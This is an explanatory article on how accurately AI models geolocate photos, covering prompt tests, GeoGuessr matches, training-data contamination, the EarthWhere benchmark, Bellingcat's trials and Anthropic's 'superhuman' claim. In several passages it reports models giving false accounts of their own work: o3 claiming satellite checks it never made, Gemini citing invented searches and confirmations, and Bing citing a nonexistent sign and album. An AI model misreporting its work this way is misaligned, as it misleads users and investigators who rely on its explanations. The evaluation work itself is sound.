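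Fermion concluded that o3 was very accurate at tourist destinations, which have many photos online, and Alexander thought this was the best rule of thumb anyone had offered. Piper's beach and the Nepalese trail fit the rule, as do the failures on the Michigan house and on another reader's unpublished photos of Siberian streets. On the Siberian photos, o3 was often thousands of kilometres out. A third reader tried a mountain landscape in Kyrgyzstan with plenty of rock and vegetation to examine. o3's first answer was Colorado, and when told to try again it suggested Australia, Europe, New Zealand and Argentina, but nowhere in Central Asia.

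Earlier models had a similar habit with cities. In *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, Street View scenes from ten Nigerian cities. The model answered "Lagos" 43.7% of the time, although each city supplied only 10% of the scenes. A model with that habit will look skilled on a photo of Lagos whether or not it has noticed anything specific to the city, so a single correct answer about a famous place is weak evidence of skill.

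### The long prompt

Whenever o3 got a picture wrong, Piper had asked it how it could have avoided the mistake and added the advice to her prompt. The prompt told o3 to list raw observations before interpreting them, keep at least two hypotheses open, draw up five candidate regions and look for reasons to reject its favourite. It also warned o3 that it tended to claim it had checked satellite images when it hadn't, much as Gemini 2.5 Pro had invented a Google Maps search.

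Piper said that the prompt markedly improved o3's performance, and Alexander took her word for it. Nobody tested this on a large set of pictures until the software engineer Sean Goedecke did a year later. In *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* (2026), he ran o3 twice on 200 photos from Wikimedia Commons and two other public collections, once with Piper's prompt and once with a short, plain one.

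| Prompt | Median error | Mean error | Within 25 km | Within 100 km | Within 500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 83.2 km | 440.7 km | 58 of 200 | 109 of 200 | 176 of 200 |
| Piper's | 102.3 km | 481.9 km | 59 of 200 | 99 of 200 | 172 of 200 |

The plain prompt did slightly better, but chance could easily produce a gap of ten photos at the 100 km radius, so the test doesn't show that Piper's prompt does harm. It does make a large benefit very unlikely, at least for ordinary outdoor scenes, which make up most of Goedecke's set. A reader of Astral Codex Ten had reported a similar result from a team's 2024 tests of GPT-4o on GeoGuessr, in which the model was more accurate when asked not to write out its reasoning.

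Goedecke's result also bears on whether o3's explanations are faithful. The prompt consisted largely of o3's own explanations of its errors. If those explanations had identified the real causes, following them should have helped. Goedecke thinks models "happily make up stories" about their own reasoning and will agree that almost any change to a prompt was an improvement. Similarly, when Alexander told o3 that the house was in Michigan, it replied that in hindsight it should have known.

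### Five rounds against Sam Patterson

In late April, Patterson played five Street View rounds against o3. His GeoGuessr rating was 1188, just below the Champion Division, while leading professionals are rated near 2,000. Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* quotes his account, in which o3 identified all five countries, came within a few hundred metres twice and finished with the higher score. o3 often took more than four minutes, while Patterson usually needed less than two.

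Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (2025) reports that o3 made the better guess in only two of the five rounds. A player can lose most rounds and still win the match because GeoGuessr adds up points across rounds. In a hypothetical match, the human is 20 km off and o3 is 60 km off in each of three rounds. Under the game's approximate scoring formula, the human outscores o3 by about 130 points per round, or 390 in all. In each of the other two rounds, o3 is 300 metres off and the human is 300 km off, so o3 outscores the human by about 910 points per round. o3 wins the match by roughly 1,400 points.

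Neither the rounds nor the total can show who is better. If two players are equally good, each has an even chance of making the closer guess in any round, so the probability that a given player wins exactly k of five rounds is C(5, k) / 32, where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k rounds from five.

| Rounds won | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 3.1% | 15.6% | 31.3% | 31.3% | 15.6% | 3.1% |

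Two wins and three wins are the most likely results for equal players, so it would make no difference if Willison's count were off by one. Even with equal players, a given player would win four or more of the five rounds 19% of the time. Two wins in five are consistent with a long-run win rate anywhere from 5% to 85% (a 95% confidence interval). If one side really wins 60% of rounds, a match would need about 200 rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. Points carry more information than wins, but in a match this short a single bad miss can decide the total.

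Alexander also objected to Patterson's scenes, which he tried himself. With no training, he often got within 10 to 50 miles. About half the scenes showed a sign with a place name, including one that read "Bienvenidos a Puerto Parra". When both players can read the name of the town, the score mostly depends on who finds the exact spot on the map. He added that Patterson hadn't used Piper's prompt, but Goedecke's result suggests this made little difference.

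Patterson's test of false metadata was more informative. He put invented GPS coordinates into the image files and reminded o3 that it could read them with a program. For one scene in the coffee-growing Andes, the coordinates pointed to the suburbs of Bangkok. o3 read them, wrote that they didn't match the landscape, and attributed them to a spoofed file or a stale GPS reading. It then located the scene correctly.

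So o3 doesn't blindly copy whatever coordinates it finds. But the experiment can't show that it would ignore correct ones, because correct coordinates don't conflict with the picture. A better test would use false coordinates a hundred kilometres away, in similar countryside. If o3's guesses moved towards them, it would be using the metadata. Removing the metadata is still the simplest way to keep it from affecting the result.

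Web search was the weaker point of the match, because Patterson had left it on and GeoGuessr forbids players to use Google or other outside sources. o3 searched in two rounds, one in Austria and one in Ireland. In Austria it read a web address on a taxi's rear window and found that the firm was based in Dornbirn. In Ireland its search terms showed that it was already considering the right road. After readers complained, Patterson repeated both rounds with search switched off and got nearly identical guesses. This time, o3 identified the Austrian city from the mountain behind it. This is good evidence that search didn't decide the match, but two rounds can't show how much search helps in general. The later benchmark EarthWhere measured that on a larger scale.

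### Images the model may have seen

A model with search turned off can still use what it learned in training. All of Patterson's scenes came from Street View, as did Alexander's featureless plain, and nobody outside the companies can check whether Google's panoramas were in the training data of o3 or Gemini. When a training set is open, anyone can measure its overlap with the test images. *X Marks the Spot* (2026) did this for OSV-5M, a large collection of street-level photos, by finding the nearest training location to every test location. Only 0.1% of the test locations were within 1 km of a training location, a far smaller overlap than in Flickr test sets like those used for PIGEOTTO.

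In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,602 Street View images, each taken at a random point near a city and facing a random direction. They put the chance that a model had already seen a particular view at near zero, because Street View consists of billions of images. That may be true of exact copies, but a model could also recognise the street from the next panorama along the road, which shows the same shopfronts from a few metres away, or from an earlier visit by Google's car, which may show them from almost the same spot. GeoGuessr players also post scenes online together with the answers.

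A more direct test is to take new photos of similar places and compare the results. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) reports such a test by the researchers behind *KoreaGEO*, a benchmark of South Korean street scenes. They took 270 new photos in Seoul, the same number as the benchmark had from Street View there, chose types of place by the same rules and removed the metadata. Several models located fewer of the new photos to within 1 km, and Gemini's accuracy fell the most. The researchers thought Gemini might have been exposed to Street View data or be more familiar with it, which would not be surprising, since Google makes both.

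However, most models did better on the new photos at 100 metres and at 20 km, probably because these were sharper and showed text more clearly. Better picture quality would offset any drop in scores from removing contamination, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Some small models also beat larger ones at 20 km, which the researchers attributed to a tendency to answer "Seoul", where all the test photos were taken.

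Contamination matters less when researchers compare two ways of using the same model. *GEO-Detective* (2025), which compared a model with and without extra tools, argues that any contamination would affect both equally. Goedecke made a similar argument about the two prompts after readers objected that the 200 photos were public. The argument is reasonable for prompts, but a tool such as reverse image search could find the original of a public photo online, which it couldn't do with a private one. The argument is weaker for comparisons between models. Goedecke found that two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, had median errors of 163.3 and 156.5 km on the same photos, nearly twice o3's. They may be worse at geolocation, but o3 may also have seen more of those photos in training. Goedecke doubted that any of the models had memorized the answers, because they would then have done better.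 The size of their errors rules out perfect recall of the whole set, but not recall of some of it.

Readers also suggested that OpenAI had trained o3 on tasks like GeoGuessr, because a computer can mark them automatically. Practice on other scenes wouldn't be contamination, since o3 would have learned the skill and not just the answers to the test. Alexander noted that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which he thought less likely to have had such practice, did almost as well as the reasoning models on one public benchmark, so the practice may not explain much.

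Researchers have increasingly built new test sets to keep models from relying on remembered images. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) introduced three, partly because models might have trained on the standard Flickr collections. But a new set made from old public photos can have the same weakness. A newly taken, unposted photo is a better test because no copy existed when the model was trained. It is also closer to what people upload. *LocationAgent* (2026) notes that Street View images differ from users' photos in viewpoint, composition and image quality.

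Testing a model on new photos still doesn't show whether the clues it lists led to its answer, because it may recognise a much-photographed trail from other people's pictures. Alexander also published his private photos with their locations, so later models may have trained on them.

### Controls for a sound test

A test that claims to measure how well a model locates photos from their contents needs the following controls.

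- **A clean file.** Save a screenshot under a neutral name, because o3 reportedly read metadata on one occasion and one team's file names contained the locations.
- **No memory of the user.** Use a fresh account or switch memory off, because o3 used its knowledge of where Patterson lived to name a trailhead.
- **Places far from the tester.** Gemini cited Willison's current location as a reason for its answer, and o3 had rough access to it too.
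- **Search switched off, or separate results with and without it.** In Austria, o3 looked up a taxi firm's web address.
- **New, unpublished photos.** Models may have trained on Street View scenes or their near copies, and the Seoul experiment left open whether Gemini had.
- **Similar picture quality in any comparison of old and new photos.** Sharper text in the new Seoul photos may have hidden the effect of contamination.
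- **Obscure places as well as famous ones, and a comparison with the model's habitual guess.** o3 did well at tourist spots and badly in Siberia and Kyrgyzstan, while GPT-4o answered "Lagos" for much of Nigeria.
- **Photos chosen in advance, with every result reported.** Piper's beach became famous because the answer was right, and Fermion's full set of ten included three misses of more than 3,000 km.
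- **Hundreds of photos.** Five rounds could not separate o3 from Patterson.
- **Scenes without place names, and the same rules for people and models.** Signs made about half of Patterson's rounds easy, and only o3 could search the web.
- **A plain prompt for comparison.** Piper and Alexander credited a long prompt with an improvement that Goedecke could not find in 200 photos.

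## EarthWhere: what web search adds and which clues models use

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Where on Earth?*, introduced EarthWhere, a benchmark of 810 images. They tested 13 vision-language models, six of them both with and without search, and tried to score whether each model's explanation relied on the right clues.

### Country questions and street-level images

In each of the 500 country questions, the model sees a 360-degree panorama and picks one of four countries, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The wrong options are usually neighbours of the right one. For example, a model may have to tell Chile from Argentina, Bolivia and Peru. The panoramas came from a dataset of human geolocation games. The researchers used one model to discard panoramas with flags, distinctive shop lettering and other obvious clues, and another to discard those with too little information.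 That left 680 of 8,041, and they kept the 500 on which players had scored best.

The other 310 images come from videos in which somebody explains step by step how they found the place. Of these, 122 are from YouTube, mostly of Europe and America, and 188 are from the Chinese site Bilibili, mostly of China. Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed the videos and proposed a list of clues, which seven doctoral students checked against the footage. They kept only visible features, such as "left-hand traffic", and not conclusions drawn from them. This produced 861 clues, a little under three per image.

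For 143 of these images the answer is a pair of coordinates, and for 167 it is a place name. A place name earns credit for each correct level, starting from the country, until the first mistake. If a hint gives the country as China and the question asks for the street, five levels remain (province, city, county, town and street), and a model that gets only the province and city right scores 0.4. The overall score averages the country answers, the place-name scores and the share of coordinates within 1 km. It mostly reflects the country questions, which make up 62% of the images.

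### Results with and without search

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 56.32%. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was GLM-4.5V with 34.71%. The overall scores below come from the project's page, UCSC-VLAA's *Where on Earth?*. The paper gives the country scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5V without search, and subtracting the street-level results from the overall scores gives the others.

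| Model | Overall | Overall with search | Country questions | Country questions with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 55.3% | 68.4% | 64.5% |
| o3 | 53.2% | 53.0% | 64.6% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5 | 50.4% | 52.7% | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 41.1% | 61.6% | 48.5% |
| o4-mini | 36.8% | 43.9% | 46.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.9% | 38.5% | 40.0% | 41.8% |
| GLM-4.5V | 34.7% | not tested | 43.8% | not tested |

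The remaining open-weight models averaged 19.6% on the country questions. That is worse than guessing, so some of their answers may have been unusable rather than wrong.

Qian and colleagues report that web search lowered country accuracy by 1.72% on average and GPT-4o's by 13.2%. GPT-4o's loss is in percentage points and amounts to about a fifth of its starting score. It accounts for the whole average loss, since the other five models gained slightly on average. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could explain most of the changes, but not GPT-4o's.

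At street level, search raised place-name scores by a relative average of 6.5%. The gain was 1.4 points on the Bilibili images and 4.7 points on the YouTube images. The coordinate answers show more clearly where search helps.

| Average of the six models | Without search | With search | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place names, Bilibili (141 images) | 21.4 | 22.8 | +1.4 |
| Place names, YouTube (26 images) | 72.2 | 76.9 | +4.7 |
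| Within 1 km, Bilibili (47 images) | 1.8% | 2.5% | +0.7 |
| Within 1 km, YouTube (96 images) | 47.3% | 57.0% | +9.7 |
| Within 200 km, Bilibili (47 images) | 50.5% | 52.3% | +1.7 |
| Within 200 km, YouTube (96 images) | 81.4% | 79.0% | −2.4 |

On the YouTube images, search raised the average share of guesses within 1 km of the correct location and slightly lowered the share within 200 km. The effect varied widely between models. o4-mini's share within 1 km rose from 27% to 53%, while o3's share within 200 km fell from 84% to 74%. The place-name gain is weak evidence because, with 26 images, it amounts to little more than one extra correct answer. A search could also find the video an image came from, which reveals the location.

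### Longer reasoning

The OpenAI reasoning models have a setting for how long they reason before answering. On the country questions, raising it from medium to high improved o3's accuracy by 1.3% and lowered GPT-5's by 1.47% with search and 2.51% without. The paper doesn't state whether these changes are relative or in percentage points, but they are small either way.

With search on, moving from low to medium effort raised the average street-level place-name score of o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 from 21.4 to 24.4 on the Bilibili images (a relative gain of 14.0%) and from 74.2 to 78.6 on the YouTube images (5.9%). The YouTube gain is doubtful because it depends on a score of 83.1 for GPT-5 at medium effort, which the paper's full results list as the score without search. Those results list 69.9 with search, which would leave the average at 74.2. High effort brought no consistent benefit, since o3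 rose from 79.7 to 90.1 on YouTube but fell from 26.8 to 22.0 on Bilibili.

In one example of what Qian and colleagues call overthinking, GLM-4.5V was shown an aerial photo of the Chinese port of Dalian. It considered Dalian, rejected it because its "coastline is different", and chose Xiamen, far to the south.

### Why search can hurt

A shop name or an unusual sculpture makes a good search query, but a dirt road between fields doesn't, because the results for "flat dry landscape" will describe many places. In one of the country questions, GPT-4o without search cited the trees and the style of fencing and correctly chose Chile. With search, it wrote that such landscapes are common in Argentina and chose Argentina. One example can't establish that search caused the error, but the second answer relies on how common the landscape is rather than on anything specific to the scene.

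In *REVERSE*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to search and saw the same limit. The model placed 48.3% of the photos in one Flickr collection within 25 km of their true locations, but only 27.5% in another with more everyday scenes and fewer landmarks. Image search often returned generic results for photos in the second collection.

Search can also mislead when it finds a match. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a blurred shopfront for which search returns similar businesses in several cities. Picking the right one reduces the model's error to a few metres, but picking the wrong one can turn a roughly correct guess into a miss of a thousand kilometres. *Thinking with Map* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-30B, with one tool at a time on 2,500 Chinese street scenes, and its results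 fit this account.

| Tool | Within 500 m | Within 2 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km | Within 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 6.7% | 28.0% | 39.8% | 60.1% |
| Web search | 1.8% | 9.6% | 29.3% | 36.7% | 49.7% |
| Map search | 16.2% | 18.8% | 28.1% | 33.8% | 44.6% |

Both tools increased the number of very close guesses and of very distant ones. Training the model to use the map tools raised the share of photos it placed within 750 km to about 73%, higher than before it had the tools. Li and colleagues' training had a more limited effect. Their finished model placed 22.5% of photos within 1 km, compared with 18.1% for a version trained to answer without tools, but it was slightly worse at 750 km (73.5% compared with 74.8%).

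An untrained model may also ignore a good result. In an example from Li and colleagues, an image search correctly identified a sculpture in Zuccotti Park, New York, but the model answered Chicago on the grounds that the buildings looked more like that city.

A reported search can be worse than none for somebody checking an explanation. EarthWhere includes a 1950s beach photo from the south coast of England. With search on, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed it about 245 km away in Ostend, Belgium, and wrote that reverse image searches confirmed the photo was "widely identified" as showing Ostend. Qian and colleagues classify this as an incomplete search, but the claimed confirmation is a more serious fault because it would reassure a reader who didn't know the answer.

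### European, American and Chinese scenes

Without search, ten models averaged 61.2 on the place names from YouTube and 18.5 on those from Bilibili. The gap is 42.7 points, which the paper writes as 42.7%. Qian and colleagues attribute it to regional bias in the models, which is plausible because public photo collections have favoured Europe and North America. Ji and colleagues found that the existing benchmarks they reviewed had no coverage of China.

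However, the two groups of images differ in more than region. Different people chose the puzzles, and Bilibili's may be harder. A hint that names the country also affects the score by removing its easiest level. The coordinate answers avoid that problem and still show a wide gap, with Gemini 2.5 Pro placing 58% of the YouTube images within 1 km and 2% of the Bilibili ones. To separate region from difficulty, researchers would need scenes from both regions that local people find equally easy.

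*From Pixels to Places* also found that models did better in North America and Western Europe than in less documented regions and, within the United States, did well in California. Newer models may have narrowed the gap for China. Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on worldwide and Chinese street scenes. GPT-5.5 placed 39% of the worldwide scenes and 35% of the Chinese scenes within 25 km, while Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 58% and 53%. Gemini placed more of the Chinese scenes within 200 km (76%) than of the worldwide scenes (63%). These sets also differ in difficulty, so the comparison is only suggestive.

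### The thinking score

EarthWhere's thinking score is meant to measure how well a model reasons about the street-level images. A judge model reads each explanation and decides, for each annotated clue, whether the explanation uses the clue to narrow down the location or support the answer, rather than just mentioning it. The plain version of the score is the share of annotated clues that pass this test.

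Some clues matter more than others, so Qian and colleagues weight them by their Shapley values. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. Here it divides the quality of an answer among the clues. Imagine revealing the clues one at a time and noting how much each improves the best possible answer. A clue's Shapley value is its average improvement over every order in which the clues could appear. In symbols, the value of clue i is

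w_i = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of clues that leaves out clue i. Here n is the total number of clues, |S| is the number of clues in S, and v(S) is the expected answer score, from 0 to 1, for someone who has only the clues in S. The thinking score is the sum of the values of the clues that the explanation uses.

In a made-up example, an image has three clues and the question asks for a town or district. The livery of a bus (B) and the design of a street-name plate (P) each identify the city. Either one scores 0.6, because the country, province and city are three of the five levels. An oddly shaped footbridge (F) scores 0 alone, but with either of the other clues it identifies the district and the score is 1.

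| Order | Added by B | Added by P | Added by F |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, P, F | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B, F, P | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| P, B, F | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| P, F, B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| F, B, P | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F, P, B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

An explanation that uses the bus and the footbridge has everything needed for a perfect answer and gets a thinking score of 0.63. One that uses the bus and the street-name plate can identify only the city, yet it scores 0.73. The plain score would give both two thirds. Adding up Shapley values can therefore reward an explanation for listing two clues that give the same information.

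### Does the score show which clues a model used?

The Shapley values depend on v(S), which Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated. Nobody measured v(S) by showing people or models the clues in S. The paper describes calculating the Shapley values from Gemini's estimates, but the published prompt has Gemini return the finished values itself, so errors in its arithmetic could enter the weights.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leading model in the test, also proposed the clues, marked the place names and judged which clues each explanation used. Its role as judge can't explain its lead on the country questions, which have one correct option. It also didn't lead on place names, where GPT-5 with search was best on Bilibili and o3 with search was best on YouTube. The thinking score is more open to bias. Among models without search, Gemini had the highest thinking score for coordinates and for place names, on both video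 sites. The researchers compared its judgments with those of people on answers from o3, o4-mini and GLM-4.5V, and found good agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). But the comparison included none of Gemini's own answers, so it couldn't detect bias towards them.

*ERGeoBench* (2026) had a similar problem because GPT-4o helped to annotate it. To check for bias, its developers also tested GPT-5 and o1, which scored 64.1 and 65.6 on single views, against 62.0 for GPT-4o, and concluded that the benchmark didn't favour GPT-4o. But a stronger model can score higher even on a benchmark that favours GPT-4o, and all three models come from OpenAI. A better check would be to have another company's model redo the annotation and see whether the ranking changed.

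Qian and colleagues defend the thinking score by showing that it correlates with the answer score. The correlations range from 0.12 for GPT-5 with search to 0.39 for GPT-4o without it. Even at 0.39, the thinking score accounts for only about 15% of the variation in answer scores. The Shapley weights raised the average correlation from 0.22 to 0.25, but the unweighted score correlated more strongly in three of the 16 model settings.

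Even a much higher correlation wouldn't show that the models used the clues, because a sharp, distinctive image makes it easier both to name the clues and to find the place. The judge gets only the text, so it can't detect when a model recognised the place first and added matching clues afterwards. The score doesn't penalise invented clues, which Talreja and colleagues found to be frequent, or give credit for a sound clue that the person in the video missed.

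The thinking score also depends on how much of its reasoning a model reveals. On the 26 YouTube place names, with search and low effort, GPT-5 had an answer score of 81.9 and a thinking score of 0.18, while o4-mini had 63.6 and 0.74. Qian and colleagues explain that GPT-5 gives only a summary of its reasoning, so a low thinking score may mean only that the model showed little of its reasoning.

EarthWhere also tested adding one to three of the annotated clues to the question as text. Answers generally improved, though GPT-4o's sometimes got worse. This is good evidence that the clues are informative, and it suggests that the models often miss them in the image, but it doesn't show which clues they rely on without this help. *From Pixels to Places* asked models to describe each photo in fixed categories, then calculated which descriptions were associated with correct answers. These were urban,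 outdoor and street-level scenes and recognisable landmarks. Those are features of easy photos, and a model may locate such photos correctly for other reasons.

### Later models

EarthWhere's leaderboard stops at GPT-5, so evidence about later models comes from comparable tests. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models that could turn, zoom and move through Street View before answering. On 42 rounds from GeoGuessr World Cup finals, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, averaging 4,352 points. The better of the two finalists' guesses in each round averaged 4,770. In a separate task, the five models best at naming places got the country right 82% to 89% of the time and the street 27% to 46%. *GeoAgent* (Mukherjee and Trivedi, 2026) likewise found that recent models do well on countries and continents but struggle to tell regions apart.

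Web search still does not reliably help models locate photos. When Mao and colleagues added it to 13 models, seven did better on the championship rounds, but only four did better on 80 other locations.

| Model | Championship rounds | With search | Other locations | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4,352 | 4,551 | 4,550 | 4,380 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,815 | 2,388 | 3,468 | 1,832 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2,016 | 3,999 | 2,717 | 3,979 |
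| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,698 | 0 | 2,184 | 125 |

Many of these differences come from whether a model answered at all, since a missing answer scores zero. Kimi K2.5 declined to answer 47 times without search and four times with it. Gemini 3.5 Flash used all 40 permitted steps on searching and scored zero in every championship round. Declining gets the lowest score, although it may be more useful to an analyst than a poor guess.

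Jiang and colleagues got more from search by adding checks. Their system has Gemini 3 Flash propose up to three locations, then tests each against text in the image, web pages and maps. One photo showed a wholesale market of a kind found in several Mexican cities. The model's first choice was Mexico City, but the businesses nearby didn't fit, so the system correctly switched to Guadalajara. Removing web search cut the share of guesses within 500 metres from 16.9% to 11.9%, but hardly changed the share within 750 km (85.9% against 85.1%).

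## Bellingcat's trials and the claim of superhuman skill

Benchmarks such as EarthWhere rank models against one another, but investigators want to know whether a model helps them locate a picture better than the tools they already have. Bellingcat, an organisation of open-source analysts founded by Eliot Higgins, has tested chatbots on this since 2023. That year's test, *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?*, found that Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard could not locate easy Canadian city scenes without heavy prompting, even when they had the correct city. Bing supported one answer with a sign that was not in the photo and an online album that did not exist.

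By April 2025, Higgins saw a dramatic improvement. In a remark Willison quoted, he compared using the new models to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one. It was "just the same job done quicker", and the cook still had to check the result.

### The 2025 trials

In June 2025 Foeke Postma, a researcher and trainer at Bellingcat, tested 20 models on 25 of the organisation's own holiday photos, for a total of 500 tests. The photos came from every continent and ranged from cities to remote countryside. Postma compared the models with Google Lens, a reverse image search tool that looks for online pictures similar to an uploaded one. The holiday photos had never been published, so Lens could not find the originals and could only match them to other people's pictures of the same places.

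Bellingcat scored each answer from 0, for no attempt, to 10, for an accurate and specific identification such as a neighbourhood, trail or landmark. A refusal scored no better than the worst guess, although it wastes less of an investigator's time than a confident answer that names the wrong country.

OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first. *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also beat Google Lens. The Czech article *AI dokáže z jediné fotky zjistit, kde bydlíte nebo pracujete*, from Centrum.cz, adds that Gemini finished behind Lens, and that Claude did worst and refused more often. It also describes two clues that led models to the right place: an address on letterboxes in the corner of a photo, and part of a company name on a passer-by's reflective vest. An investigator could check either by zooming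 in and looking up the text.

The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) pointed out that even the best models beat Lens only narrowly, and that this sounded quite different from the excited reports about ChatGPT in April. The blog attributed the difference largely to the comparison with reverse image search. Piper was astonished that o3 could find her beach at all, while Postma asked whether it did better than a standard tool.

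Two months later Bellingcat repeated the trial in *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. Bellingcat dropped five photos because they had appeared in the June article, leaving 20. The best performer was Google's AI Mode, a search feature that runs on a version of Gemini 2.5. GPT-5, which OpenAI had just released, was considerably worse than o4-mini-high, even in its "Thinking" mode. In one case o4-mini-high correctly identified a city street with skyscrapers behind it, while GPT-5 Thinking chose the wrong country. Bellingcat also tried GPT-5 Pro, which cost €200 a month, on five of the hardest photos, and it was no more accurate than o4-mini-high.

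The clearest example was a photo of a hotel on the shore at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel beyond the dunes. In June most models identified the country but not the town. Many of them identified the wheel and answered Scheveningen, a larger resort less than 20 km down the coast that also has one, though on a pier rather than among dunes. In August GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro placed the hotel in France, and AI Mode became the first model to name Noordwijk.

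Scheveningen is a good guess by the usual measures, earning about 4,940 of 5,000 points under GeoGuessr's approximate formula and counting as correct at the 25 km radius. But it is the wrong town, which makes it a wrong answer for an investigator. The explanation makes the guess more tempting because the photo does show a wheel and Scheveningen does have one. The dunes rule out Scheveningen, but a model that bases its guess on the wheel may never mention them.

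Twenty photos are too few to show that GPT-5 was worse in general, and it did better than o4-mini in EarthWhere. Bellingcat also tested consumer subscriptions, whose settings can differ from those in a benchmark. OpenAI withdrew o4-mini-high, the winner of the June trial, when it released GPT-5, so investigators who had adopted it had lost access by August.

### What Anthropic claimed

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, a study of how its models could help with military intelligence and weapons development. One part covered working out where a person was when they took a photo, which intelligence agencies do to find targets. Anthropic concluded that leading language models are "now approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos".

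The evidence was a test on 6,000 photos from a public Flickr collection. Anthropic chose photos with precise location tags, balanced them by continent and removed those that nobody could locate, such as drawings and extreme close-ups. Each model received only the picture, with no metadata, search or other tools. Anthropic had no human results on these photos, so for comparison it used the errors that Haas and colleagues had recorded when people played 458 GeoGuessr duels against PIGEON.

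| Model or group of players | Images | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Flickr | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flickr | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Champion Division | Street View | 151 km | not given |
| Master Division | Street View | 174 km | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | Flickr | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Flickr | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Flickr | 385 km | 16.7% |
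| Gold Division | Street View | 1,714 km | not given |

The comparison is weak because the people and the models located different pictures. PIGEOTTO's median error was about six times as large on one standard collection as on another. The gap between Mythos Preview and the Champion Division is only fourfold, so the difference in pictures could explain all of it. The same comparison would also have rated PIGEON superhuman in 2023, since its median error on its own test set was 44.4 km.

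It's hard to say which side the comparison favours. Anthropic notes that the players could turn and move around, which should have helped them, while the models saw one fixed frame. But the players also faced the duel's countdown and couldn't skip a bad scene, whereas Anthropic had removed the hopeless photos.

The models probably didn't get this result by memorising photos. The Flickr collection has long been public, but Anthropic also tested the models on images newer than their training data and reports a similar distribution of errors.

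The models are also far from finding an exact spot. Mythos Preview missed by more than a kilometre on over three quarters of the photos. Its median error was about a fifth of Opus 5's, but it placed only about a third more photos within 1 km, so most of the improvement was in finding the right region or city. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 had almost the same median error, but an investigator would prefer Kimi K3 because it placed 1.7 times as many photos within 1 km.

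Anthropic attributes Mythos's improvement over Opus to better vision and more knowledge of the world. In its example, Mythos 5 correctly placed a photo of a pub called the Stags Head in Cape Town. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both matched the pub to a better-known Stags Head in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 then answered Wellington, while Opus 5 wavered and chose Melbourne. The models that chose Scheveningen had made the same kind of mistake by matching one clue with its most famous example.

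### The October 2026 trial

Bellingcat tested the claim the following month. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) used 52 photos that had never appeared online, many of them harder than those in earlier tests. They tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Mistral; the open-weight Kimi; the commercial service GeoSeer; and GeoClip, a specialised system that doesn't generate text. Each had to give a single pair of coordinates, rather than name a region or list several towns.

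The trial used two scores. The GeoGuessr score measured whether a system could find the general area. Cutting an error from 500 km to 50 km gains about 1,260 points, while cutting it from 5 km to 500 metres gains about 15. Postma and Ramalho devised the Mean Log Score to measure accuracy over the last few kilometres. It runs from 0 to 100 and rises by the same amount whenever the error shrinks tenfold.

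Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The leading systems placed more than half of the 52 photos within 25 km of the correct location, and several systems placed at least ten within 1 km. GeoSeer's fast version refused four photos as unsuitable, Mistral's model refused one, Kimi failed to give coordinates for one, and Gemini 4 Argon repeatedly timed out on another.

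Ten out of 52 is 19%, close to the 18% to 24% that Anthropic's best three models achieved on Flickr photos. The two tests agree better than the dispute over the word "superhuman" might suggest. In both, the systems were often in the right area but usually more than a kilometre from the camera. Because the sample is small, a system that gets ten right could have a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 32%, so the trial can't finely rank the leaders. It also didn't directly test the models behind Anthropic's claim, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

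Postma and Ramalho concluded that geolocation had improved markedly since 2025. They are very likely right, because the newer test used harder photos and set a stricter standard by requiring one pair of coordinates. The size of the improvement is unknown, since the photos, scoring and models had all changed. Postma and Ramalho also reported that, under specific conditions, the best models narrowed down a location faster than a person could, and that tools Bellingcat is building for AI agents gave promising early results.

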